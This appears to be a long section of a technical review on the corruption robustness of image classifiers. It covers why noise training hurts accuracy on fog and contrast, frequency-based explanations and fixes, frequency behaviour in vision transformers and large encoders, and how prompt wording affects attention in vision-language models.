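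On the released JPEG files, these average losses almost disappear. The noise-trained network scores 52.3% on fog and the ordinary one 52.4%, and on contrast they score 35.8% and 35.9%. Compression lowers the ordinary network's fog score by 7.6 points but the noise-trained network's by only 1.7, so the noise-trained network's tolerance of compression hides its weakness on fog. Some loss remains at the highest severities, including 2.5 points on severity 5 fog. Researchers who use only the released files could easily miss the trade-off.

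### Noise errors and adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues showed that noise training and adversarial training are closely related, although one uses large random changes and the other uses tiny, carefully chosen ones.

Consider a linear classifier, whose errors all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. Let $d$ be the distance from a clean image to that boundary. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves the image towards or away from the boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the error rate on noisy copies of the image is

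$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

An error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23 from the original image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy lies $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$ from the original, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. A small error rate in noise therefore implies that a much smaller change in exactly the right direction will also cause an error.

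Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula by experiment. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest misclassified image. Most distances were close to the linear prediction. They also applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for any classifier. If the error rate $\mu$ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. So a network can't be robust to small changes in noisy images unless it makes very few errors on those images.

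This explains why both training methods reduce errors on noise, but not why both increase errors on fog. White noise is equally strong in every direction, so the error rate on it depends only on the distance to the boundary. Fog moves an image a long way in a few directions, and training may have moved the boundary closer in those directions even as it moved it further away in most others.

Ford and colleagues could not find a suitable adversarially trained ImageNet network to test. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested two and found far larger drops in accuracy than on CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet-152 scored 49.1% on fog and 42.8% on contrast, while an adversarially trained one scored 4.6% and 9.3%. These results are for the compressed files, so compression doesn't always hide the problem.

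### The argument from frequency

Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off in three steps:

1. Training on noise makes a network less sensitive to high frequencies.
2. The network then relies more on low frequencies.
3. Corruptions that mainly change low frequencies, such as fog and low contrast, therefore do it more harm.

A classifier with two inputs, one low-frequency and one high-frequency, shows how this could work. Suppose the low-frequency input averages +4 for cats and −4 for dogs, with a variance of 16, and the high-frequency input averages +1 and −1, with a variance of 1. Each input is equally informative, since in both cases the average equals the standard deviation. If the inputs vary independently and normally, the best weight for each is its average divided by its variance. Adding noise with a variance of 4 to both inputs during training has these effects:

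| | Ordinary training | Training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of low-frequency input | 4/16 = 0.25 | 4/20 = 0.2 |
| Weight of high-frequency input | 1/1 = 1 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Average score for a cat | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 |
| Share of score from low frequencies | 50% | 80% |
| Effect of a one-unit change in the low-frequency input, relative to the score | 12.5% | 20% |
| Effect of a one-unit change in the high-frequency input, relative to the score | 50% | 20% |

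Noise added during training drowns out the weak high-frequency signal but not the strong low-frequency one, so the classifier learns to rely more on low frequencies. Low-frequency disturbances then affect the classifier 60% more than before, and high-frequency ones 60% less.

The example fits the cloud that fog adds to a picture, but not a pure loss of contrast. Lower contrast shrinks both inputs by the same factor, so the sign of the score, and therefore the answer, stays the same. A possible explanation for contrast that doesn't involve frequency is that a network trained on noise learns to treat faint differences as noise, and low contrast makes every difference faint.

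### Results for ResNet-50

Yin and colleagues tested the trade-off on ImageNet with ResNet-50, again using noise up to 0.4 and corruptions applied in memory. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over the severities. It includes AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations that its designers tuned for clean accuracy.

| Corruption type | Ordinary training | Noise training | AutoAugment |
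|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 42.1 | 67.9 | 58.3 |
| Shot noise | 42.9 | 68.2 | 58.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9 | 69.6 | 58.0 |
| Glass blur | 41.9 | 52.2 | 50.7 |
| JPEG compression | 66.3 | 70.0 | 68.9 |
| Elastic transformation | 56.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Pixelation | 58.3 | 61.7 | 68.1 |
| Defocus blur | 50.2 | 52.9 | 54.1 |
| Zoom blur | 36.6 | 36.5 | 34.0 |
| Brightness | 69.8 | 66.9 | 74.1 |
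| Contrast | 44.5 | 35.8 | 56.6 |
| Fog | 57.2 | 47.4 | 65.3 |
| Average of the 12 types | 50.9 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| Clean images | 76.2 | 74.3 | 77.3 |

Noise training raised average accuracy by 6.5 points but lowered it by about 10 points on fog and about 9 on contrast. Clean accuracy fell by only 2 points, so a general decline can't explain these losses.

### Evidence for each step

Fourier heat maps support the first step. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, noise training made the network far more robust to high-frequency waves and slightly less robust to the lowest-frequency ones. Adversarial training had the same effect on CIFAR-10.

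Yin and colleagues then tested random noise of the same total strength, limited to different bands of frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, with at most one cycle in each direction, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two. With high-frequency noise, the other two did much better than the ordinary network.

The adversarial changes that still fool the adversarially trained network also suggest that it relies more on low frequencies than an ordinary network does. These changes are concentrated at low frequencies, much like photographs, whereas those that fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network are spread fairly evenly over the spectrum.

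The filter experiments are the most direct test because they involve no noise training. With the low-pass filter, ResNet-50 was 34.7% accurate on contrast, close to the noise-trained network's 35.8%, and it was even less accurate than that network on fog. Removing fine detail is therefore enough to cause losses of this size, even in a network that was never trained to separate faint differences from noise. The high-pass filter raised accuracy to 64.6% on fog and 49.1% on contrast.

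On CIFAR-10, the high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption type, but the pattern was similar. Accuracy fell by 2 points on fog, 4 on contrast and 18 on impulse noise.

Şirin and colleagues' tests of texture classifiers provide separate evidence for the last step. The classifiers relied on low frequencies even without noise training, and mild fog cut their accuracy by up to 70% compared with clean images.

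The filter results also show that ignoring fine detail can explain only a small part of what a network gains from training on noise. The low-pass filter keeps 45² of the 224² coefficients, so it removes about 96% of the energy of white noise. Yet it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on Gaussian noise by only 4 points, compared with 25 for noise training. A network trained on noise must also learn to cope with the noise that remains at lower frequencies, or to use fine detail in a way that noise disturbs less.

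Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, found a similar gap with a different method. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that made its early layers respond similarly to an image and a blurred copy of it. Average accuracy rose by 2 points on blur but fell by 2 on noise, 2 on fog and 1 on contrast. The losses on fog and contrast were expected, but they came without any gain in robustness to noise, and differences this small could partly be chance.

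A push-pull network, whose design imitates inhibition in biological vision, was 14 points more accurate than the ordinary network on noise, but 6 points less accurate on fog and 4 points less accurate on contrast. The trade-off can therefore arise from a network's architecture as well as from its training images.

### Training on low-frequency noise

If training on high-frequency disturbances protects against high-frequency corruptions, training on low-frequency ones should protect against fog. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with "fog noise", random noise that has the same average strength as the fog corruption at every frequency:

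$$\text{fog noise} = \sum_{i,j} z_{i,j}\,U_{i,j}, \qquad z_{i,j} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a single wave, and $\sigma_{i,j}$ matches that wave's typical size in the change fog makes to an image. The table gives percent accuracy on fog.

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.1 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| Training on fog noise | 90.9 | 87.3 | 81.2 | 71.8 | 46.3 |

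The heat maps showed that the training increased robustness to low-frequency waves, as intended. Accuracy on fog still fell at every severity, by 28 points at severity 5, so robustness to individual low-frequency waves is not enough for robustness to fog.

Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, which carry broad patterns. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can therefore learn to ignore high-frequency detail without losing much accuracy, but would lose much more by ignoring the broad patterns.

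This explains why fog noise might not help, but the size of the loss probably has another cause. Fog and fog noise have the same spectrum but change a picture differently. Fog blends the photograph with a cloud, so part of the change is a negative copy of the photograph. This copy weakens every wave in the picture by the same proportion, which reduces contrast. Fog noise adds waves with random signs, so it strengthens a wave in the picture about as often as it weakens one.

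In the four-pixel row from the previous section, (10, 4, 2, 4), the one-cycle wave has a strength of 4. Halving the contrast always reduces it to 2. A random change of the same size would make it 2 half the time and 6 the other half, so the average would stay at 4.

The spatial structure differs too. At the edge of an object, broad and fine waves line up, and the negative copy preserves this alignment. Random signs destroy it and leave shapeless blobs. A network trained on fog noise thus learns to discount broad patterns unrelated to the object. In real fog, the object's own broad patterns are fainter, and the network may discount them as well. Yin and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

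Saikia and colleagues found that a different kind of low-frequency training does help. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on contrast-altered images from 100 ImageNet classes. Error fell on fog, frost, brightness and even some kinds of noise, while error on clean images stayed at 11.8%. Contrast changes rescale the waves already in the picture, as fog does but fog noise does not. However, the same fine-tuning increased error on blur.

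Training on a wide mixture of corruptions helped little with fog. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one of the corruption types they could generate, then tested each network on the missing type. Compared with an ordinary network, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 85.0% on glass blur and from 82.3% to 90.2% on contrast, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog. Fog accuracy had less room to improve, though the ordinary network still scored 6 points lower on fog than on clean images.

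More recent work suggests that poor transfer is common. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) adds noise inside the network, shaped to match how the network's activations change when an image is modified. It reports that robustness gained this way from one image modification mostly did not carry over to others, with limited exceptions, mainly among types of noise and brightness changes.

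### Avoiding the trade-off

Training with AutoAugment can improve a network's accuracy on noise, fog and contrast together. Compared with ordinary training, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 13 points on Gaussian noise, 8 on fog, 12 on contrast and 1 on clean images. Of the 12 corruption types that Yin and colleagues tested, accuracy fell only on zoom blur, from 36.6% to 34.0%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only on pixelation.

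Yin and colleagues removed AutoAugment's brightness and contrast operations to keep the test fair, but they may not have removed every operation that changes contrast. AugMix takes its operations from AutoAugment, and Saikia and colleagues list autocontrast and equalize among them, both of which change an image's contrast. If these remained, some of the gain on contrast and fog could come from training on similar changes. AutoAugment also did not help at every frequency. Its heat maps still showed areas where the network was less robust than the ordinary one.

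Changing how noise is used in training may also reduce the harm to fog and contrast accuracy. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained ResNet-50, adding noise to only half of the images in each batch and using a single strong noise level of 0.5. Accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 29% to 58%, while accuracy on fog fell only from 46% to 44% and accuracy on contrast stayed at 39%. With Inception v3, the same method improved accuracy on fog and contrast by 1 to 2 points.

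However, Rusak and colleagues used the released JPEG files, on which Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network also showed almost no average loss. The new method's results therefore can't show that it avoids the losses on uncompressed images.

Rusak and colleagues got a stronger result by training a network on both noise and stylised images, which keep an object's shape but replace its texture. The network reached 57% accuracy on Gaussian noise, 57% on fog and 53% on contrast. Training on stylised images without noise gave 41%, 47% and 43%. Compression could hide a loss, but it is unlikely to create gains over the ordinary network of 11 points on fog and 14 on contrast.

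*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) proposed another method, which adds noise to one square patch of each image and leaves the rest clean. In Rusak and colleagues' comparison, a network trained this way scored 45% on Gaussian noise, 54% on fog and 39% on contrast. The network may keep using fine detail because part of each image is clean. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) still recommends patches for adding noise without losing accuracy on clean images.

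### Combining networks with different frequency biases

Saikia and colleagues trained two networks and averaged their predictions, instead of training one to handle everything. Both started as ResNet-50s trained on AugMix and DeepAugment images. They fine-tuned one on Gaussian noise and blur while penalising rapid variation in the output of its first layer, and fine-tuned the other on contrast changes.

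Averaging any two networks usually improves accuracy, so the specialised pair should be compared with a pair that has no special frequency bias. On ImageNet-C, the ordinary pair has an mCE of 51.9 and a clean error of 24.0%, while the specialised pair has an mCE of 47.9 and a clean error of 22.7%. The specialised pair's corruption error fell from 43 to 36 on Gaussian noise and from 46 to 35 on contrast, but stayed at 53 on fog.

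The gains on noise and contrast are partly unfair, because the networks had trained on those corruptions. Saikia and colleagues also tested a pair without this fine-tuning, whose networks differed only in the first-layer penalty. This pair had an mCE of 49.7 and matched or beat the ordinary pair on all 15 corruption types. So a network biased against high frequencies can make the pair more robust to noise without making it worse on fog.

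It is less clear that specialisation itself is responsible. In a smaller experiment with 100 classes, Saikia and colleagues fine-tuned both networks in a pair on noise, blur and contrast changes, which gave an average error of 29.0% on corrupted images. Training one network on noise and blur and the other on contrast lowered this only to 28.4% and slightly raised the error on clean images. Adding the first-layer penalty lowered the error on corrupted images to 25.9%, so most of the benefit came from the penalty.

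The full method also helped with real fog. On images of objects cropped from DAWN, a set of traffic photographs taken in severe weather, the error rate in fog was 26.3% for a standard network, 19.0% for the ordinary pair and 17.7% for the specialised pair.

### Changing the order of frequencies in training

In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined two frequency-based methods in a single network. They trained a small vision transformer with DINOv2's self-supervised method on 50,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. For the first three quarters of training, they used images at half the usual resolution, which removes fine detail. For the last quarter, they used full-size images and added noise patches.

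The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The baseline for the noise patches alone trained for 200 rounds, and the baseline for the other two columns trained for 250.

| Corruption type | Low resolution first | Noise patches | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | −2.5 | +27.0 | +25.4 |
| Contrast | +3.8 | +1.9 | +4.6 |
| Fog | +1.2 | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| Glass blur | +0.1 | +1.2 | +3.4 |
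| Motion blur | +2.2 | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Defocus blur | −1.8 | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| Zoom blur | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Clean images | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.2 |

Training on blurry images first made the network better on contrast and fog but worse on noise. This training might be expected to make a network depend on low frequencies, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network relied more on fine detail because it appeared late in training. They infer this mainly from the pattern of errors, so it is not independent evidence for the frequency argument.

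The noise patches greatly improved accuracy on noise without reducing it on fog or contrast. However, the combined method's overall advantage disappeared when Zhang and colleagues trained a larger transformer on all of ImageNet. The method's error on ImageNet-C was 56.7%, compared with 56.5% for standard training, and its accuracy on clean images was 1.6 points lower. At that size, its main benefit was that it needed much less computation.

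### Differences between blurs

The usual grouping treats all blurs as high-frequency corruptions, so training on noise should help with all of them. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training. The first three columns use Yin and colleagues' results, and the last uses Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 results on compressed files. A dash means there is no result.

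| Blur | Noise training, ImageNet | Noise training, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | +10.3 | +23.7 | +23.4 | +4.0 |
| Gaussian | – | +6.3 | +9.4 | – |
| Zoom | −0.1 | +1.2 | +2.3 | −4.8 |
| Defocus | +2.7 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −17.3 |
| Motion | – | −3.6 | −0.3 | −8.3 |

Glass blur is the only blur on which performance improves substantially in both noise-training experiments. It is also the only one that swaps pixels at random, which creates irregular fine detail as well as removing some of the original. That may make it more like noise than the other blurs. Defocus and motion blur only average neighbouring pixels, so a network gains little protection against these blurs by learning to ignore fine irregularities.

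In zoom blur, objects far from the centre appear in several places at once, and ignoring fine detail doesn't remove the extra copies. Saikia and colleagues' specialised pair of networks had a higher corruption error than the ordinary pair on both zoom blur (66 against 61) and motion blur (56 against 49), even though one of the specialised networks had trained on Gaussian blur.

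## Frequency sensitivity in transformers and large pretrained models

The evidence for a trade-off between noise and fog comes mainly from ResNet-50 and small CIFAR-10 networks, which are all convolutional. Most large image encoders are now vision transformers, which combine information from different parts of an image through attention. Some researchers argue that attention favours low frequencies and convolution high ones. If so, a transformer should handle noise better than a similarly accurate convolutional network, but handle fog and low contrast worse.

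### Attention as an average over patches

A vision transformer represents each image patch as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, every patch receives a weighted average of the lists from all patches:

$$z_j = \sum_i A_{ji}\,v_i, \qquad A_{ji} > 0, \qquad \sum_i A_{ji} = 1$$

Here $v_i$ is a transformed copy of patch $i$'s list, and $A_{ji}$ is the weight that patch $j$ gives to patch $i$. The layer calculates these weights from the image.

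Averaging usually reduces the differences between patches. Suppose one of the numbers takes the values (10, 4, 2, 4) across a row of four patches, and each patch gives half its weight to itself and a quarter to each neighbour. The result is (7, 5, 3, 5), which is what the blur in the earlier four-pixel example would give. A second round gives (6, 5, 4, 5), and further rounds approach (5, 5, 5, 5).

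Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved that attention weights of this kind always have this effect in the long run. If $D$ keeps only the average over the patches and $H$ keeps everything else, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\lVert H(A^t z)\rVert}{\lVert D(A^t z)\rVert} = 0$$

"High frequency" in this theorem means any difference between patches, even a pattern as broad as a bank of fog. The theorem therefore shows that attention alone would eventually erase every pattern, but it does not show that attention favours broad patterns over fine ones.

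Real transformers also multiply the averages by learned weights and use a residual connection to add the result to each patch's previous values. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argued that these steps only slow the loss of high frequencies. In *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (2024), Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner showed that they can reverse it. In their simplified layer, if attention alone multiplies a pattern by $\lambda$ and the learned weights multiply it by $h$, the whole layer multiplies it by $1 + h\lambda$. In the four-patch example, $\lambda$ is 1 for the average, 1/2 for the one-cycle wave and 0 for the two-cycle wave.

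| | Average | One-cycle wave | Two-cycle wave | One-cycle wave relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Attention alone | 5 | 2 | 0 | 40% |
| With residual connection, $h = 1$ | 10 | 6 | 1 | 60% |
| With residual connection, $h = -1/2$ | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 120% |

When the weight is negative, the layer subtracts a blurred copy from the original, which sharpens the image. Training sets the weights, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine whether a particular transformer acts as a low-pass filter.

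### Measurements on small networks

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, compared a tiny vision transformer with ResNet-50, training both with the same recipe. They took the Fourier transform of each layer's output. The transformer's attention layers nearly always weakened the finest variation between patches, except in the earliest layers, where they strengthened it. Its MLP layers, which process each patch separately, and ResNet-50's convolutions strengthened this variation.

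They then added random noise $\delta$ to the test images, one narrow frequency band at a time:

$$x' = x + \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(M_f \odot \mathcal{F}(\delta)\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and the mask $M_f$ keeps only the chosen band. The transformer was vulnerable to low-frequency noise and ResNet-50 to high-frequency noise, as the low-pass account predicts. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports a filtering test that is consistent with this, in which convolutional networks depended more than transformers on high-frequency texture.

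It is less clear that smoothing between patches causes this difference, because the smoothing and white noise mostly involve different frequencies. A 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches gives a 14-by-14 grid, which can represent at most 7 cycles across the image. More than 99% of the energy of white noise is in finer waves, which the transformer has to process when it turns each patch into a list of numbers, before any attention.

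Attention could reduce the effect of noise by averaging across patches. Pixel noise disturbs each patch independently, so an equal average of four patches halves the random error. Fog and low contrast change neighbouring patches in similar ways, so averaging doesn't remove their effects. A transformer could therefore be robust to noise without relying on low image frequencies in general.

In another experiment consistent with this, Park and Kim limited attention to a small window around each patch on CIFAR-100. Windows of 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 patches gave similar clean accuracy, but the larger window was clearly more robust on the corrupted version of the dataset. The robustness result is an average across corruption types, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from noise.

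### The influence of training

Park and Kim trained their models with the same recipe, which makes their comparison fairer than most, but the results may not apply to transformers trained in other ways. Dovonon and colleagues measured how each kind of layer in published models changes the ratio of patch differences to the patch average. Their models included ViT-L and DeiT3-L, two large vision transformers with different training recipes. Attention lowered the ratio by 0.54 in ViT-B and by 1.01 in DeiT3-L, but left it almost unchanged in ViT-L (+0.01). The MLP layers raised the ratio by 0.62 in ViT-L and lowered it by 0.60 in DeiT3-L.

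Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026), in *Spec²R*, also found opposite trends in two transformers of the same size and patch width. They tracked the average frequency of variation between patches along the three directions that matter most in the final layer. In DINO, the self-supervised predecessor of DINOv2, this frequency fell over the first seven blocks and then levelled off. In DeiT-III, which learned from labels, it rose, mainly because of the MLP layers in blocks 5 to 8. Attention did not raise it noticeably in either model.

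They then fine-tuned only DeiT-III's MLP layers and classifier, with a penalty on rising frequencies. After about 1,300 training steps, the model's attention followed objects more closely than DINO's did, and the model became more robust to adversarial attacks. Brief fine-tuning can thus change a transformer's internal frequencies without updating the weights of its attention layers.

Patch width doesn't explain all the differences either. In *HAFI-VLM*, Cui, Su and colleagues (2026) compared the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, which both use 14-pixel patches, and a supervised transformer with 16-pixel patches. They measured what share of the variation between patches was low-, middle- or high-frequency at each layer. Each encoder had its own profile, which hardly changed across six sets of images with very different spectra. Fine-tuning the whole encoder to answer questions about text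 in photographs changed the profile only slightly.

The difference between CLIP and DINOv2 must therefore come mostly from their training methods or data. Krishnamachari and colleagues also found that both training method and architecture affect a network's gradient profile. But for ImageNet they used ready-made models, so differences in training could explain some of the apparent effect of architecture.

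### Fine detail in large encoders

An encoder that smooths away fine detail should do badly on images that contain only fine detail. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this by removing all spatial frequencies below 32 cycles per image. It trains a linear classifier on each frozen encoder's output, using 16 filtered images per class, and tests it on other filtered images. The table gives averages over 11 datasets.

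| Encoder | Accuracy on high frequencies alone (%) | Share of clean accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 56.1 | 65 |
| DINOv2 | 49.5 | 60 |
| SigLIP | 44.7 | 54 |
| CLIP | 36.7 | 49 |

All four encoders keep a lot of useful fine detail, so a large transformer is not simply a low-pass filter. DINOv2 and SigLIP have nearly the same clean accuracy (about 82–83%, judging by the two columns), yet DINOv2 is more accurate when images contain only fine detail. Learning from captions, as SigLIP does, may lead an encoder to discard details that captions rarely mention.

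The classifiers were trained on filtered images, so these results show what information the encoders keep, not how robust they are. Keeping fine detail could help an encoder when fog hides broad patterns, but it could also make the encoder more vulnerable to noise. The ImageNet tests described earlier show no sign of this trade-off. DINOv2 lost less accuracy than CLIP under both mild fog and mild noise, although the DINOv2 model was also much larger.

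In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) looked for frequency information at different depths of two CLIP encoders and the base version of DINOv2. They divided each image's energy into 12 frequency bands and trained a linear model to predict the share in each band from the encoder's values. They used 10,000 images from ImageNet and 10,000 from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

The predictions were worst at the first stage, best in the middle layers and somewhat worse again at the output, whereas repeated low-pass filtering would produce a steady loss of high-frequency information. The poor result at the first stage is probably partly due to the method, because that stage is linear and averaging its output over all patches cancels out fine waves, whatever their energy. The later decline can't be explained this way, but it affected the whole spectrum, not just the high frequencies.

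CLIP's final step, which shrinks its output to match the text encoder's, lost no more frequency information than a random reduction to the same size. In DINOv2, the loss came from summarising the patches in a single vector. Neither result shows whether the encoder can recognise an object from a given frequency band, because the linear model only predicted how much energy the band contained.

### Sensitivity of large encoders

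*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) measures sensitivity more directly, using the gradient that an attacker would follow to make CLIP misclassify ImageNet photographs. Middle and high frequencies accounted for 90.2% of the gradient's energy in CLIP-B/32, 89.0% in CLIP-B/16 and 89.3% in CLIP-L/14, so patch width and model size made little difference. The share was 94.8% in a version of CLIP-L/14 that takes 336-pixel images. This could be because 336-pixel images have 2.25 times as many frequency components as 224-pixel ones, and all the extra components are high-frequency.

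As with the earlier gradient profiles, these percentages partly reflect how many of an image's waves are high-frequency. If a tenth of the waves count as low-frequency, a network equally sensitive to every wave would also have 90% of its gradient energy in the high-frequency waves.

*Fourier Compressor* (2025) compares an encoder's outputs for an original image and an altered version. It treats each output as a grid of patches and separates low frequencies, which capture broad variation across the grid, from high frequencies, which capture fine variation. For every kind of alteration tested, the lowest quarter of the frequencies stayed closer to the original than the highest quarter. This is weak evidence that encoders protect low-frequency information in particular, because the low frequencies also have much more energy, so a disturbance of the same size changes them proportionally less.

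### A shift in sensitivity or a general reduction

Pretraining on more images could shift a network's sensitivity from one frequency band to another, as noise training does, or reduce it in every band. Yin and colleagues' filter experiments suggest how each change would affect errors.

| Effect of pretraining on sensitivity | Noise | Blur | Fog and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower at high frequencies, higher at low ones | fewer errors | fewer errors | more errors |
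| Lower at low frequencies, higher at high ones | more errors | more errors | fewer errors |
| Lower at all frequencies | fewer errors | fewer errors | fewer errors |

Pretraining also improves general accuracy, so a shift might appear as an unusually small gain instead of a loss. The Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt-101's results fit a general reduction better than a shift, since its gains were large for both contrast and noise and no corruption type got worse. But a general reduction should also have helped with glass blur and zoom blur, which barely improved.

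One possible reason is that sensitivity tests add waves to a picture, while blur removes them. A network can learn to ignore unwanted waves at every frequency and still fail when the detail it needs is missing. Low contrast also weakens waves but keeps their relative strengths, so the network may still recognise the pattern.

Most measurements of large encoders can't distinguish a shift in sensitivity between frequencies from a general reduction, because they include only each frequency band's share of the total. Those shares stay the same if pretraining halves the sensitivity at every frequency. Both the CLIP gradient figures and the layer profiles from Cui and colleagues have this limitation.

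A direct test would use waves of the same strength to make Fourier heat maps for encoders that differ only in size or in the amount of pretraining data. None of these studies does that for large pretrained encoders. Zhang and colleagues made heat maps for DINOv2-style models, but to compare training methods, and those models learned from ImageNet photographs instead of a web-scale collection. Compared with standard training, their combination of low-resolution images and noise patches greatly reduced errors at the lowest frequencies and reduced them over much of the rest of the spectrum, but increased them in a band between the middle and high frequencies.

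### How a question's wording affects attention

In a vision-language model, the image frequencies that matter may also depend on the question. Cui and colleagues point out that the image encoder usually can't adapt to the question because it receives only the image. They added a route that supplies low-, middle- and high-frequency information according to the question. Compared with fine-tuning alone, this raised accuracy on questions about text in photographs from 64.3% to 68.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 85.2% to 86.2% for Qwen2.5-VL.

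The language model can also adapt to the question without any such addition, by using different patches. Bucarelli and colleagues studied this in versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL with 2 and 8 billion parameters. They used 500 photographs from GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday scenes, and 500 computer-generated pictures of simple objects from CLEVR. For each picture they wrote four short questions, ranging from whether an object is present to the colour of an object in a particular position. They also put each question inside a longer request that politely asked the model to read it carefully and answer directly.

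Their measure starts with the attention that the question's words give to each patch, in the language model's second-to-last attention layer. They average this over the words, take the Fourier transform of the resulting map and calculate the share of energy $W_k$ in each ring of frequencies. The effective bandwidth is

$$G = \frac{1}{\sum_k W_k^2}$$

If all the energy is in one ring, $G$ is 1. If it is spread evenly over seven rings, $G$ is 7. The overlap measure mentioned earlier is

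$$S = \sum_k W_k\,\Delta F_k$$

where $\Delta F_k$ is the energy in ring $k$ of the change to the image. The answer's drift is the drop in the log probability of the correct answer when the altered image replaces the original:

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{clean}) - \log p(\text{altered})$$

The table compares short and long questions over 78 altered versions of each picture. Arrows run from short to long questions.

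| Model and pictures | Reduction in drift variance (%) | Bandwidth | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, CLEVR | 35 | 5.90 → 7.47 | 78.9 → 97.3 | 77.4 → 94.7 |
| 8 billion, CLEVR | 81 | 7.98 → 7.90 | 95.2 → 98.6 | 92.4 → 96.8 |
| 2 billion, GQA | 24 | 5.75 → 5.92 | 73.4 → 84.3 | 71.6 → 82.8 |
| 8 billion, GQA | 70 | 5.82 → 5.97 | 83.9 → 84.9 | 81.6 → 82.9 |

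Longer wording reduced drift variance by 70–81% in the larger model, but by only 24–35% in the smaller one. Bucarelli and colleagues argue that longer wording increases bandwidth, spreading attention over more frequencies so that less of it coincides with any one corruption. The table supports this only partly. The largest reduction in variance came with a slightly narrower bandwidth in this layer, although bandwidth increased in an earlier one. Variance fell by only 35% where bandwidth increased most.

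The reduction in variance also exaggerates the practical benefit. Once a model is almost certain of the correct answer, the log probability of that answer is close to zero and can vary little. Changes of answer are a better measure, and they became less common in 12 of 16 comparisons, by 24% on average. For the larger model on GQA, the accuracy lost to image changes fell only from 2.3 to 2.0 points. For the smaller model on CLEVR, it rose from about 1.5 to 2.6 points. Most of the accuracy gain on altered images also appeared on clean images.

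The longer wording may have helped mainly by specifying how to answer. In one example, the smaller model ranked "white" as the best answer to both versions of a question about a wall, but the log probability of "white" was −19.4 after the short question and −0.2 after the long one. The score counts only the exact answer text, so a model about to reply with a full sentence would score very low.

A control experiment on 100 GQA pictures fits this explanation. The average size of the drift was 1.07 for short questions, 0.80 with neutral padding, 0.76 with extra text about objects and regions, 0.56 with a brief instruction to answer with the most appropriate option, and 0.54 with the polite wording. The two wordings that reduced the drift most were the ones that specified how to answer.

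The overlap $S$ is a separate test of the frequency explanation, but both overlap and drift rise with the overall strength of a corruption. Bucarelli and colleagues therefore also compared different questions about the same altered picture. In this comparison, the correlation between overlap and drift was about 0.15 to 0.38, which accounts for 2% to 15% of the variation in drift.

The overlap also compares rings that cover different frequency ranges. The method divides the frequencies in the attention map and in the picture into the same number of rings and matches the rings by position. However, the coarse attention map for a GQA picture can represent at most 8 cycles across the picture, while a photograph 500 pixels wide can contain up to 250.

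Bucarelli and colleagues repeated the GQA test on LLaVA-OneVision, which is from a different model family. They tested only its smallest version, which has half a billion parameters. The correlation between overlap and drift was 0.34, similar to Qwen3-VL's before the stricter comparison. The longer wording again increased bandwidth slightly, from 15.7 to 16.3 out of a possible 20. Accuracy on altered pictures hardly changed (76.9% to 77.0%).

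In three of the four Qwen3-VL runs, high-frequency image changes caused the least drift. For the larger model on GQA, the average drift was 0.20 for high-frequency changes, 1.13 for low-frequency changes and 1.50 for mid-frequency changes. However, very few of the altered images counted as high-frequency, and they differed in strength from the others, so the result is weak evidence that vision-language models are robust to noise.

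## Robustness or familiarity with corrupted web images

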